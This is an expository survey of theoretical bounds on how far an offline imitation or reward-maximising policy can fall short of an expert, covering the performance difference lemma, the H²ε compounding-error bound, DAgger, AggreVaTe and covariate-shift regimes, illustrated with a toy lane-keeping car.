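# Performance bounds for policies that combine imitation of an expert with reward maximisation on offline data

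## The gap to the expert and how it is measured

Imitation learning trains a machine to copy recorded behaviour, while reinforcement learning trains it to collect reward, a number that scores each step. Both are *offline* when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. Many offline methods now combine the two by copying an expert's actions and also favouring actions that earn high reward. The central theoretical question about these methods is how much worse than the expert the resulting policy can be once it runs on its own.

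Recordings of good driving show a car near the middle of its lane and the small corrections that keep it there. They never show the car with two wheels on the verge, because the expert never drove there. A policy trained only on these recordings will sooner or later make a small error and let the car drift outwards, and it must then pick an action with no example to copy. *DriveMLP* (2026), a study of a small driving planner, describes imitation as the dominant way to train such planners and lists this drift into unseen states among the method's fundamental weaknesses.

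Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, ran roughly this experiment in a driving simulator. The policy learned from about 3.3 hours of recordings and acts 20 times a second, so a one-minute drive involves 1,200 decisions. On held-out moments from the same recordings, its steering differed from the expert's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kieto does not treat this figure as evidence that the car can drive, because the expert produced all the held-out states. The car did drive for hours without a collision, alone on the road, though Kieto classes this as an observation and not a controlled measurement. An earlier policy, trained on about seven minutes of driving, crashed in about one run in ten. So drift is not always ruinous, and low error on the expert's states does not show whether a policy will drive well on its own.

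### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by sets of states and actions, a transition rule P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1. An episode starts in a random state and lasts H decisions, where H is the horizon. "Markov" means that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. For the car, that is its position, its speed, the traffic and perhaps its last action.

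A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the expected total reward over an episode, so J(π) lies between 0 and H. Write π_E for the expert and π̂ for the learned policy. The gap to the expert is

J(π_E) − J(π̂),

which is positive when the learner is worse. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call it the imitation gap. Some authors count costs instead of rewards, which reverses the order of the subtraction and changes nothing else.

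The proofs rely mainly on four more quantities. The notation is simpler if the state includes the step number.

- The value V^π(s) is the expected reward from state s to the end of the episode when π chooses every action.
- Q^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the action in s is a and π chooses from then on.
- The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) measures how much better a is than π's usual behaviour in s. Averaged over π's own actions it is zero.
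- The state distribution d_π(s) is the average share of the H steps that π spends in s. The expert's is d_E.

Some results concern tasks with no fixed end. In these tasks, a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight, and the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), replaces H. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

In a toy example, a car is either in the lane or on the verge, and it can either hold the wheel straight or turn. Holding in the lane or turning on the verge puts the car in the lane at the next step, and the other action puts it on the verge. The reward is 1 for each step that begins in the lane and 0 for each step that begins on the verge. The car starts in the lane, and H is 3. The expert always chooses the action that leads to the lane, so its return is 3. The learner turns one time in ten while in the lane.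 On the verge, where it has no examples, it always holds and so never gets back. Its chance of being in the lane is 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third, so its expected return is 2.71 and the gap is 0.29.

### Three kinds of recorded data

What a learner can do about that gap depends on what the data records. The simplest datasets contain the expert's states and actions but no rewards. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies this case without assuming that the expert is optimal. The learner can use behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. Without rewards, it cannot tell harmful mistakes from harmless ones, so it must treat all disagreements with the expert alike. It also cannot deliberately aim to outperform the expert, though it may avoid the expert's random mistakes by always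 choosing the expert's most common action in each state.

If the recordings of the expert also include the reward at each step, the learner can estimate the expert's value in the states the expert visits. But a critic (a learned estimate of Q) is useful mainly for comparing actions, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same state provides data on only one action there. For the toy car, such data would show that holding the lane earns 1 per step, but they would include no wrong turn and no driving onto the verge, so the learner would have no evidence of how much reward either one loses. If the expert varies its actions, the rewards do begin to separate better choices from worse ones.

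Mixed-quality data with rewards come from several drivers, some of them bad. They can show what happens when a car is on the roadside verge and how to get it back on the road, and a learner can join the good part of one drive to the good part of another. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) place datasets on a line from purely expert recordings to recordings that cover every state and action, and note that most practical datasets fall between the two, often at an unknown point. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) reports that cloning failed in driving because of a shift in states, even with a modern Transformer, and gives this as the reason to use methods that weigh the consequences of actions.

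Maximising reward, however, causes distribution shift. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can only do better than the recorded behaviour by acting differently from it. The shift then has two sources: the new policy visits different states, and maximising an estimated value favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high.

### The performance difference lemma

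Nearly every guarantee for these methods begins with one identity, the performance difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of its first statements, while Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, also credit Howard's work of 1960. For any two policies π and π′,

J(π) − J(π′) = H · 𝔼[ A^π′(s,a) ], with s drawn from d_π and a from π(·|s).

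The difference in return between π and π′ is the sum of the scores of the actions π takes. An action's score is how much better it is than what π′ would have done, assuming π′ takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof is short. Run π for one episode and write V for V^π′, with V = 0 once the episode is over. At each step, let s be the current state and s′ the next one. The differences V(s′) − V(s), added over all H steps, collapse to −V(s₁), because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Both policies start from the same distribution of first states, so the average of V(s₁) is J(π′). Hence J(π) − J(π′) is the average, over episodes of π, of the sum of

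r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Given s and a, the average of r(s,a) + V(s′) is Q^π′(s,a) by the definition of Q, so each term averages to A^π′(s,a). Summing the H terms gives H times their average under d_π, which completes the proof.

With discounting, the same argument weights step t by γ^t and replaces H with 1/(1−γ). *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) contains this version. The only remaining term is a discounted value far in the future, which goes to zero as the episode lengthens.

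The lemma holds for any pair of policies, so there are two ways to apply it to the expert and the learner. Putting the learner in the place of π gives the *learner's-states form*:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) = H · 𝔼[ −A^E(s,a) ], with s from d_π̂ and a from π̂.

Here A^E is the expert's advantage function. Putting the expert in the place of π gives the *expert's-states form*:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) = H · 𝔼[ A^π̂(s,a) ], with s from d_E and a from π_E.

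The toy car shows that the two agree in total and disagree about where the damage arises.

| Step | Learner's-states form | Expert's-states form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19 |
| 2 | (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) × 1 = 0.19 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On the learner's states, a wrong action at step 1 or 2 lowers the expected return by exactly 1, since the expert would then take over and return the car to the lane one step later. The learner acts wrongly more often at step 2 because the car may already be on the verge. On the expert's states, the car is always in the lane and the chance of error stays at 0.1, but a wrong action at step 1 lowers the expected return by 1.9 because the learner stays in control and cannot recover. Step 3 contributes nothing in either column because the episode ends before its action can have an effect.

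Where distribution shift enters a proof depends on which form the proof uses. In the learner's-states form, it enters through the average, which is over states that nobody recorded. The loss from each mistake is measured by the expert's advantage and may be small. The largest such loss from one wrong action is the recoverability of the problem. In the expert's-states form, the average is over recorded states, and the shift enters through A^π̂, which depends on everything the learner does after leaving them. A^π̂ can be as large as the number of steps remaining, which is why the classical bound for cloning is quadratic in the horizon.

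Swamy and colleagues sort imitation algorithms by which of the two forms they use. Methods built on the learner's-states form need access to the environment and an expert who can answer questions about any state the learner reaches. Methods built on the expert's-states form need only stored trajectories, but they must guard against a much larger family of possible Q functions, one for every policy the learner might produce. Only the second kind of method is available to an offline learner. Such a learner can sample d_E but not d_π̂, and it does not know A^π̂, so it cannot compute either form exactly, and every offline guarantee needs a further assumption.

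### Distances between distributions

To derive a statement about reward from how closely the learner's actions match the expert's, a proof needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The total variation distance TV(P,Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. For a finite set of outcomes, it is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|. If a quantity lies between 0 and B, its averages under P and Q differ by at most B · TV(P,Q).

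The toy expert spends all three steps in the lane, while the learner spends 90.3% of its time there and 9.7% on the verge. The total variation distance between their state distributions is therefore 0.097. Multiplying this by H = 3 gives 0.29, which is the whole gap because reward in this example depends only on where the car is. In general, the gap is at most H times the total variation distance between the two policies' state-action distributions.

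The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average under P of the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x):

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) ).

The KL divergence is zero only when P and Q coincide, and swapping its arguments can change its value. For the toy car, KL(d_E‖d_π̂) is −log 0.903, about 0.10, but KL(d_π̂‖d_E) is infinite because the learner visits the verge and the expert never does. The order of the arguments can therefore matter a great deal when a KL divergence is used to penalise a policy.

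Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance in terms of the KL divergence: TV(P,Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2). With the numbers above, it gives an upper bound of 0.23 on the total variation distance, whose true value is 0.097. The resulting bound on the gap to the expert is 0.68, while the true gap is 0.29. Some later proofs avoid this looseness by using the Hellinger distance, a related measure.

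Given that waste, why use KL divergence at all? Because it splits neatly over time. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the first state's probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. In the ratio between the expert's trajectory probability and the learner's, everything cancels except the actions. So the KL divergence from expert trajectories to learner trajectories is

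H · 𝔼[ KL( π_E(·|s) ‖ π̂(·|s) ) ], with s from d_E.

That average includes only states the expert visits, so a learner can work on reducing it from recordings alone. For the toy car it comes to 3 × 0.105, or 0.32.

Neither total variation distance nor KL divergence reflects how close two actions are when the actions are real-valued and chosen without randomness. If the expert steers at 0.50 and the learner at 0.51, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the KL divergence is infinite. Kieto's car, with its small average steering error, would score as badly as a car that steers into a wall, so continuous actions need separate tools.

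### Realisability and coverage

Two assumptions appear in almost every theorem. One concerns the policies under consideration and the other concerns the data.

*Realisability* is the assumption that the set of policies the learner searches contains the expert. Suppose the set contains only "always hold" and "always turn". Neither matches the toy expert, which holds in the lane and turns on the verge. If gusts of wind sometimes push the car out of the lane, so that even the expert spends 1% of its time on the verge, "always hold" disagrees with the expert on only 1% of recorded states. Its validation error is therefore low, even though it is wrong every time the car leaves the lane. More data will not fix this, but adding a policy that reads the state, holding in the lane and turning on the verge, restores realisability.

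In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) separate easy from hard imitation problems mainly by whether the expert is in the learner's policy set. If it is, enough data can drive the error on the expert's states to zero. If it is not, the remaining error tends to concentrate where it does harm. Their example is a car that approaches a yellow light and has its own previous action among its inputs. In human driving, the last action predicts the next one almost perfectly, so the learner comes to rely on it, and one mistaken touch of the brake then keeps the car braking.

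A method with a critic may instead assume that its set of value functions contains Q^E, the expert's own value function. This can be a much weaker assumption, for example when many actions are equally good and only the expert's arbitrary choice among them is complicated. Viano and colleagues prove that this assumption suffices if the learner can query the expert along the learner's own trajectories. They also prove that it does not suffice offline, where, without a stronger assumption, the amount of data any algorithm needs must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy class.

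The *coverage coefficient* C* compares the recorded data with the policy the learner wants to compete with, which may be the expert or something better. Let μ(s,a) be the share of the recordings that consists of action a in state s, and let d(s,a) be the same share for that policy. C* is the largest value of d(s,a)/μ(s,a) over all pairs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that C* is never below 1. This follows because each set of shares adds up to 1, so d cannot be smaller than μ everywhere.

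For example, a comparison policy might spend 90% of its time holding in the lane and 10% turning back from the verge. In the recordings, 60% of the entries are holds in the lane, 30% are turns in the lane, 8% are holds on the verge and 2% are turns back from it. The ratio of the policy's share to the recordings' share is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for holding in the lane and 0.1/0.02 = 5 for turning back from the verge, so C*, the larger of the two, is 5. If a critic's average error on the recordings is 0.01, its average error along the comparison policy's path is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. If the recordings contained no turns back from the verge, C* would be infinite and the argument would give no finite bound.

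Data recorded by the comparison policy itself have C* = 1. A learner with pure expert data can still face distribution shift, because C* compares the data with the comparison policy and does not account for the states the learner actually reaches. Spencer and colleagues account for those states with a ratio, the learner's state distribution divided by the expert's. For the toy car, C* relative to the expert is 1, but this ratio is infinite.

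### Upper, lower and vacuous bounds

An upper bound is a value that the gap cannot exceed in any decision process that meets the stated assumptions. A lower bound is proved by constructing at least one such process in which the gap is at least a given size. When the two match, only new assumptions can tighten the upper bound. Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain such a match in the simplest setting, with one state and one decision, where C* is one divided by the best action's share of the data. With N recordings and C* of at least 2, their method falls short of the best action by at most the order of √(C*/N), up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can improve on that order in the worst case.

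Some lower bounds apply to every possible algorithm and others to only one, a distinction that readers of this literature have sometimes missed. Foster and colleagues stress that the well-known quadratic lower bound for cloning is of the second kind. It shows that one version of cloning can do badly, but does not rule out a better offline method.

A bound is vacuous if it is true but rules nothing out. Total reward lies between 0 and H, so the gap can never exceed H, and any bound of H or more is vacuous. Pinsker's inequality is also vacuous once the KL divergence reaches 2, because it then allows a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. Long horizons make this a practical problem. For a one-minute drive of 1,200 decisions, a bound of H² times the error rate is vacuous unless the policy errs less than once in 1,200 decisions, and at half that rate it still allows the loss of half the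 total reward. Such a bound can show how the gap grows but still be useless for certifying that a particular car is safe.

### When the learner beats the expert

The gap, as defined, can be negative. If an expert drives slowly on an empty road and earns 0.6 per step, while other drivers in a mixed dataset go faster without coming to harm and earn 0.8, a learner that copies the faster drivers has a gap of −0.2H.

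In the learner's-states form, every term in the average is zero or negative if the learner's actions have an expert advantage of zero or more in every state it visits. The learner is then at least as good as the expert, however far its states are from the expert's. Pure imitation gives no information about which actions meet this condition, but rewards can identify them if the data contain the alternatives and the critic evaluates them correctly.

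Many theorems in offline reinforcement learning measure the shortfall from the best possible policy π*, which is never negative. They convert easily:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) = [ J(π*) − J(π̂) ] − [ J(π*) − J(π_E) ].

Any bound on the learner's shortfall is therefore also a bound on its gap to the expert, though a loose one if the expert is mediocre. If a theorem limits the learner's shortfall to 0.05H and the expert is known to fall short by 0.2H, the learner beats the expert by at least 0.15H. A bound of 0.05H on the gap alone would not show whether the learner beats the expert.

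## Why copying the expert can cost the square of the horizon

An offline learner can estimate how often its actions differ from the expert's in the states the expert visited. Write ε for that error rate, averaged over the H steps of an episode. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ H²ε.

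The loss can grow with H² because the learner has H chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake can reduce its total reward by an amount on the order of H if it never recovers.

### From an error rate to a lost return

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, give a short proof that needs nothing beyond elementary probability.

1. Let the expert run an episode, and at each state draw the action that the learner would have taken there. The chance of a disagreement at step t is ε_t. These chances average to ε, so they add up to Hε.
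2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). So at most a fraction Hε of the expert's episodes contain any disagreement.
3. Episodes without a disagreement are exactly as likely when the learner is in control, because the same actions in the same states have the same consequences. The learner collects all the reward in them that the expert does.
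4. In the remaining episodes the expert earns at most H and the learner earns at least 0. The gap is therefore at most Hε × H.

The expert's-states form of the performance difference lemma also gives the H²ε bound, and shows when it is pessimistic. A mistake at step t can lose at most the H − t + 1 rewards from that step onwards. If the learner errs equally often at every step, these losses sum to at most εH(H+1)/2, about half of H²ε. The loss can reach the full H²ε only if all the mistakes happen at the start.

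That is how the example showing the bound to be tight works. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote its result in costs. In rewards it becomes

J(π̂) = (1 − εH) · J(π_E).

The learner loses everything with probability εH and otherwise does as well as the expert. For example, suppose a road forks at the first step. The expert goes left and earns 1 at each of 100 steps, while the right-hand road earns nothing and never rejoins the left. A learner that always goes right at the fork, but would match the expert at every later point on the left-hand road, is wrong in one of the expert's 100 states. Its error rate is 0.01, but its return is 0. The bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which equals the learner's actual loss.

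No sensible cloning algorithm would produce that learner, since every recording shows the expert turning left. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about Ross and Bagnell's own example, where a cloned policy has a gap of zero after one recorded episode. The example therefore shows that no better guarantee can follow from ε alone, but it doesn't show that cloning will do this badly with a given amount of data.

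### The same error rate with different consequences

Less contrived mistakes can also compound. The toy car from before earns 1 for each step that begins in the lane. If it has a 1% chance of turning onto the verge at each step in the lane, and never returns once it does, it loses 36.6 on average over 100 steps.

Ross and colleagues also quote an example by Kääriäinen (2006) about predicting a sequence. In training, the learner sees the correct previous symbol and predicts the next one with error rate ε. In use, it sees its own previous prediction instead. The expected number of mistakes over H symbols is

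H/2 − [1 − (1−2ε)^(H+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2.

An alternating sequence of 0s and 1s behaves this way. If a learner writes the opposite of the last symbol, one slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip corrects the pattern. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 28.7 mistakes, compared with 1 if the errors were independent.

| Pattern of mistakes | H = 100, ε = 0.01 | H = 100, ε = 0.0001 | H = 200, ε = 0.0001 |
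|---|---|---|---|
| Fork in the road, equal to H²ε | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| Toy car that never leaves the verge | 36.6 | 0.49 | 1.98 |
| Kääriäinen's sequence | 28.7 | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| Independent errors | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the loss in the three compounding cases but only doubles it for independent errors. At the higher error rate, the losses for the car and the sequence are well below H²ε/2, because by the end of the episode the learner has often already gone wrong and cannot do so again or, in the sequence, has got back in step.

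### Experts who vary their actions

All this assumes a deterministic expert. If the expert sometimes chooses differently in the same state, a learner that always picks one action will disagree with some recordings even when nothing is wrong with it. Syed and Schapire allow for this, and for such experts they prove a weaker bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, and an error rate of at most ε at every step,

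J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 2√ε · H².

The square root comes from splitting the states into two groups at a threshold ε₁. In the first group, the expert takes the learner's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁, and ignoring the expert's rarer choices reduces total reward by at most ε₁H². The other states make up at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of the expert's visits, because the overall error rate is at most ε, and they reduce total reward by at most (ε/ε₁)H². Setting ε₁ = √ε makes both bounds equal to √ε·H².

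A good expert is easier to copy. Syed and Schapire prove a second bound,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 4εH³ + Δ,

where Δ is how far the expert falls short of the best possible policy. Halving the error rate now halves the first term, whereas the earlier bound needs a quarter of the error rate to shrink by half. Their explanation is an optimal expert who tosses a coin between two actions. No deterministic learner can match the coin more than half the time, but since the expert is optimal both actions must be optimal too, and the learner loses nothing by always taking one of them.

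Despite its extra factor of H, the term 4εH³ is smaller than the general bound of 2√ε·H² whenever √ε is below 1/(2H). Above that point, the general bound exceeds H and rules nothing out. For H = 100 and ε = 0.000001, the general bound is 20 and the new one is 4 + Δ, where Δ is how far the expert falls short of the best return. If the expert is within 1 of the best return, the new bound is at most 5. If the expert falls short by 30, the new bound is 34 and the general bound is tighter.

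### The discounted version

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, extend the analysis to tasks with no fixed end. Here ε is the KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's, averaged over the expert's states, and rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Their bound is

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 2√2 · R_max · √ε / (1−γ)².

The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality, in a looser form than the one given earlier, to turn the KL error into a bound of √(2ε) on the average total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions. Because a different action now can change every later state, the policies' state-action distributions can be up to 1/(1−γ) times as far apart. Finally, the return is 1/(1−γ) times the average reward, and rewards span 2R_max, so the bound on the difference in return gains both of these factors. The effective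 horizon is therefore squared, as H was, because errors change later states and rewards add up over time.

With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bound is about 28,284·√ε. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore vacuous unless ε is below 0.00005.

Xu and colleagues support the quadratic dependence with a small example. One choice at the start leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step or to one with a reward of −1. The expert chooses the good state with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85, so at γ = 0.99 their expected discounted returns differ by 9.9. The policies differ only in the starting state, which has weight 1−γ in the discounted state distribution, so the average KL error ε is only about 0.00011. The gap in return is therefore about 9 × ε/(1−γ)².

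This confirms that the gap can scale with the square of the effective horizon, but here the square is multiplied by ε, whereas in the theorem it is multiplied by √ε. For the same numbers, the theorem's bound is 295, about thirty times the true gap. The example therefore does not show that √ε/(1−γ)² is tight. With a fixed horizon H, the corresponding bound H²√ε is too large, because the KL divergence between whole trajectories is Hε, and applying Pinsker's inequality to that gives H^(3/2)·√(ε/2).

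For a deterministic expert that belongs to the learner's policy set Π, Xu and colleagues also work out how much data a given gap requires. A policy with a true error rate above ε will agree with all m recorded state-action pairs with probability at most e^(−εm). Adding this up over the policies in Π shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, any policy that fits the recordings perfectly satisfies

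J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 2R_max · [log|Π| + log(1/δ)] / [m(1−γ)²].

With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 requires about 336,000 recorded pairs. Doubling the effective horizon would quadruple that number.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The square appears because ε describes the wrong states. Suppose instead that ε′ is the learner's error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, and let u be the recoverability constant, the most reward that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

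J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ uHε′.

For the proof, consider a series of drivers who share the wheel. Driver t lets the learner act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, so driver 0 is the expert and driver H is the learner. Drivers t−1 and t differ only at step t, in a state the learner has reached, and the expert is in control afterwards in both cases. If the learner's action there matches the expert's, the two returns are equal. If it doesn't, they differ by at most u. Adding up the H comparisons gives u times the expected number of the learner's mistakes, which is uHε′. (This is the learner's-states form of the performance difference lemma with every wrong action charged at the maximum price.)

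How much this helps depends on u. In the toy car u is 1, and with H = 100 and ε′ = 0.01 the guarantee is a gap of at most 1. At the fork u is 100, and the guarantee is again 100. Other tasks fall in between because the expert's behaviour gradually erases the effect of where it started. If that effect is multiplied by e^(−δ) at each step, u is of the order of 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), which is about 10 for δ = 0.1 and does not depend on the horizon.

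To make ε′ small, a learner needs the expert's answers in states that the expert would not have visited. Ross and Bagnell had proposed two ways to get them. *Forward training* learns a separate policy for each step, in order, each on the states that the earlier policies produce, which is hopeless when H is in the thousands. *SMILe* keeps one policy but makes it a random mixture that shifts slowly from the expert to the learned policies. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the simpler method that Ross and colleagues put in their place:

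1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy, and have the expert label every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states that later policies will never reach. The theory requires only that the expert's average share of control tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. In the experiments, letting the learned policy take every action after the first round often worked best.

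Online learning theory explains why DAgger can produce a policy with a low error rate on its own states, even though each round changes which states those are. It studies forecasters who must commit to a prediction before seeing the data used to evaluate it. Similarly, each round of DAgger evaluates the current policy on states collected after that policy was trained. Training on all earlier rounds is called Follow-the-Leader. For loss functions that are strongly convex (curved like a bowl), this strategy's average loss over K rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If that best policy's average loss is ε_K, at least one of the K policies must have a loss on its own states close to ε_K. With K of the order of uH, up to logarithmic factors, and unlimited samples in each round, the gap is at most uHε_K plus a constant.

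The number ε_K can be much larger than the ε of behaviour cloning, because a single policy now has to match the expert in the lane, on the verge and wherever else the learners went. If the policy set is too small to include such a policy, more rounds won't help. With u = 1 and H = 100, uHε_K improves on H²ε only if ε_K is less than 100 times ε. That is a wide margin, but it shrinks as u rises.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A linear controller learned from small images to imitate a person's steering, with about 1,000 new data points per lap. Cloning did not improve as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds, DAgger had a policy that never fell, whereas SMILe's still fell about twice per lap after 20. They also trained controllers to play Super Mario Bros.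 with a planning program as the expert, and the cloned controller kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so even additional recordings contained no example of what to do when standing right up against one.

DAgger requires an expert who remains available and can say what to do in unfamiliar states. This is harder for people than for a planning program. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, and experts then struggle to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over and when to hand control back. Such human-gated methods tend to do well in experiments, but the expert can stay in control for long stretches and take the system far from the states the policy would reach on its own.

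### Charging each mistake what it costs

The bound uHε′ counts every mistake as u, however trivial, and DAgger's training treats disagreements with the expert in much the same way. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes how this can go badly wrong on a road near a cliff. After a policy drives straight off the edge, the expert can only go straight on, which is very easy to imitate. A method that only counts disagreements may therefore settle on that policy.

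Their remedy, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), is an early use of reward inside imitation. In each training episode, the current policy acts until a randomly chosen step, where it tries an action, and the expert then takes over until the end. The total cost from that step onwards is a sample of the expert's cost-to-go, which is the expert's Q function expressed in costs instead of rewards. After many such episodes, the learner trains a new policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, using the data from all rounds so far, as DAgger does.

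In rewards, this amounts to choosing actions with a high expert advantage A^E. By the learner's-states form, the gap is exactly H times the average of −A^E over the learner's own states and actions, so AggreVaTe trains on the quantity that matters and has no need of u. Its guarantee is

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ H(ε_class + ε_regret) + a term that vanishes with more rounds.

Here ε_class is the average reward per step that the best policy in the set loses compared with always taking the action the expert's Q function ranks highest. The term ε_regret is the online learner's average shortfall against that best policy, and it also goes to zero for a suitable learner.

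Suppose two policies each make one mistake per 100-step episode. One brakes slightly late on an empty road, which lowers its return by 0.1, and the other drives off a cliff, which lowers its return by 50. With u = 50, the bound uHε′ is 50 for both, but measured by advantage their gaps are 0.1 and 50. AggreVaTe also changes the target from the expert's action to the best action given that the expert will take over afterwards, so the learner can outperform the expert where the expert's own choice is not the best one.

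This information is hard to collect. In the basic version, a whole episode yields a cost estimate for only one action in one state, and the expert must be willing to take control after a deliberately bad action. If the learner explores actions at random and estimates their costs by regression, the guarantee also weakens, to a multiple of √|A| times the square root of the regression error, where |A| is the number of actions. Still, Ross and Bagnell argue that even a crude estimate may improve a policy, such as knowing that driving off a cliff has a very high cost.

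### Three regimes of covariate shift

Statisticians call distribution shift *covariate shift*. Cloning often works despite the H²ε bound. Spencer and colleagues explain this by sorting imitation problems into three regimes, according to whether the policy set contains the expert and whether the expert's recordings cover the states the learner will visit.

In the *easy* regime the policy set contains the expert, so H²ε shrinks to zero with enough data. Spencer and colleagues found that commonly used imitation learning benchmarks fall in this regime, and that plain cloning performs excellently on them once the policy class is large enough. A new method's success on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that it handles compounding errors.

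In the *hard* regime, the policy set does not contain the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Some error then always remains, and the recordings don't show what to do in those states. Spencer and colleagues consider a performance gap that grows with the square of the horizon unavoidable here without repeated access to the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) similarly argues that interaction helps because a learner that runs its policy during training sees the states it will face in use and can learn to recover from mistakes.

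The remaining regime they call *Goldilocks*. The policy set still lacks the expert, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so the learner's share of visits to any state is at most C times the expert's. An error rate of ε on the expert's states can then become at most Cε on the learner's, and putting that into the recoverability bound gives

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ min(CuHε, H²ε).

If the expert spends 1% of its time on the verge and the learner spends 5%, C is at least 5. With C = 5, u = 1, H = 100 and ε = 0.01, plain cloning is guaranteed a gap of at most 5, compared with 100 under the general bound. If C = 20 and u = 5 instead, the two bounds are equal and the extra assumptions don't improve the guarantee.

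Spencer and colleagues also propose ALICE, a family of algorithms designed to remove the factor C. ALICE uses a simulator to find out which states the learner visits, and adjusts the training loss on the stored recordings to match. This reduces the gap to the order of Hε without further queries to the expert, but an offline learner has no simulator.

The regimes also bear on a dispute about why cloning fails. De Haan and colleagues (2019) attribute faults like the car that keeps braking because it has just braked to *causal misidentification*, in which the learner mistakes a correlate of the expert's action for its cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those experiments observes every relevant variable, so there is no hidden confounder, and cloning would learn the correct policy given unlimited data, full coverage and a rich enough policy set. They blame too little data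 or too small a policy set, which lets the learner rely on an input whose distribution changes as soon as the learner takes control. They concede that an unobserved cause would be harmful even with infinite data.

### What a fixed number of recordings can buy

So far we have taken ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues study what a learner can guarantee from N recorded episodes in the *tabular* setting, where there are finitely many states, S in total, and the learner treats each one separately. The expert may follow a different rule at each of the H steps.

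If the expert is deterministic, a cloned policy can be wrong at a given step only in states that the recordings don't show at that step. A state that the expert visits at that step with probability p is missing from all N recordings with probability (1−p)^N, so it adds at most p(1−p)^N to the expected error rate. This product is at most about 0.37/N for any p. It stays small because the recordings almost surely include common states and the expert seldom visits rare ones. Summing over the S states gives an expected error rate of at most the order of S/N, so by the H²ε bound the gap is at most of order SH²/N.

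Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. In a state it has never seen, a learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, so it can only guess. They construct a decision process in which such guesses compound. Unlike the fork in the road, this lower bound applies to every learner, including one that can query the expert throughout N episodes of its own. DAgger therefore cannot beat cloning in the worst case. This is compatible with the bound uHε′, because u is close to H where a wrong action is irreversible.

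| What the learner has | Upper bound | Lower bound | Values for S = 50, H = 100, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N recordings | SH²/N | SH²/N | 5 and 5 |
| N episodes with an expert to question | SH²/N | SH²/N | 5 and 5 |
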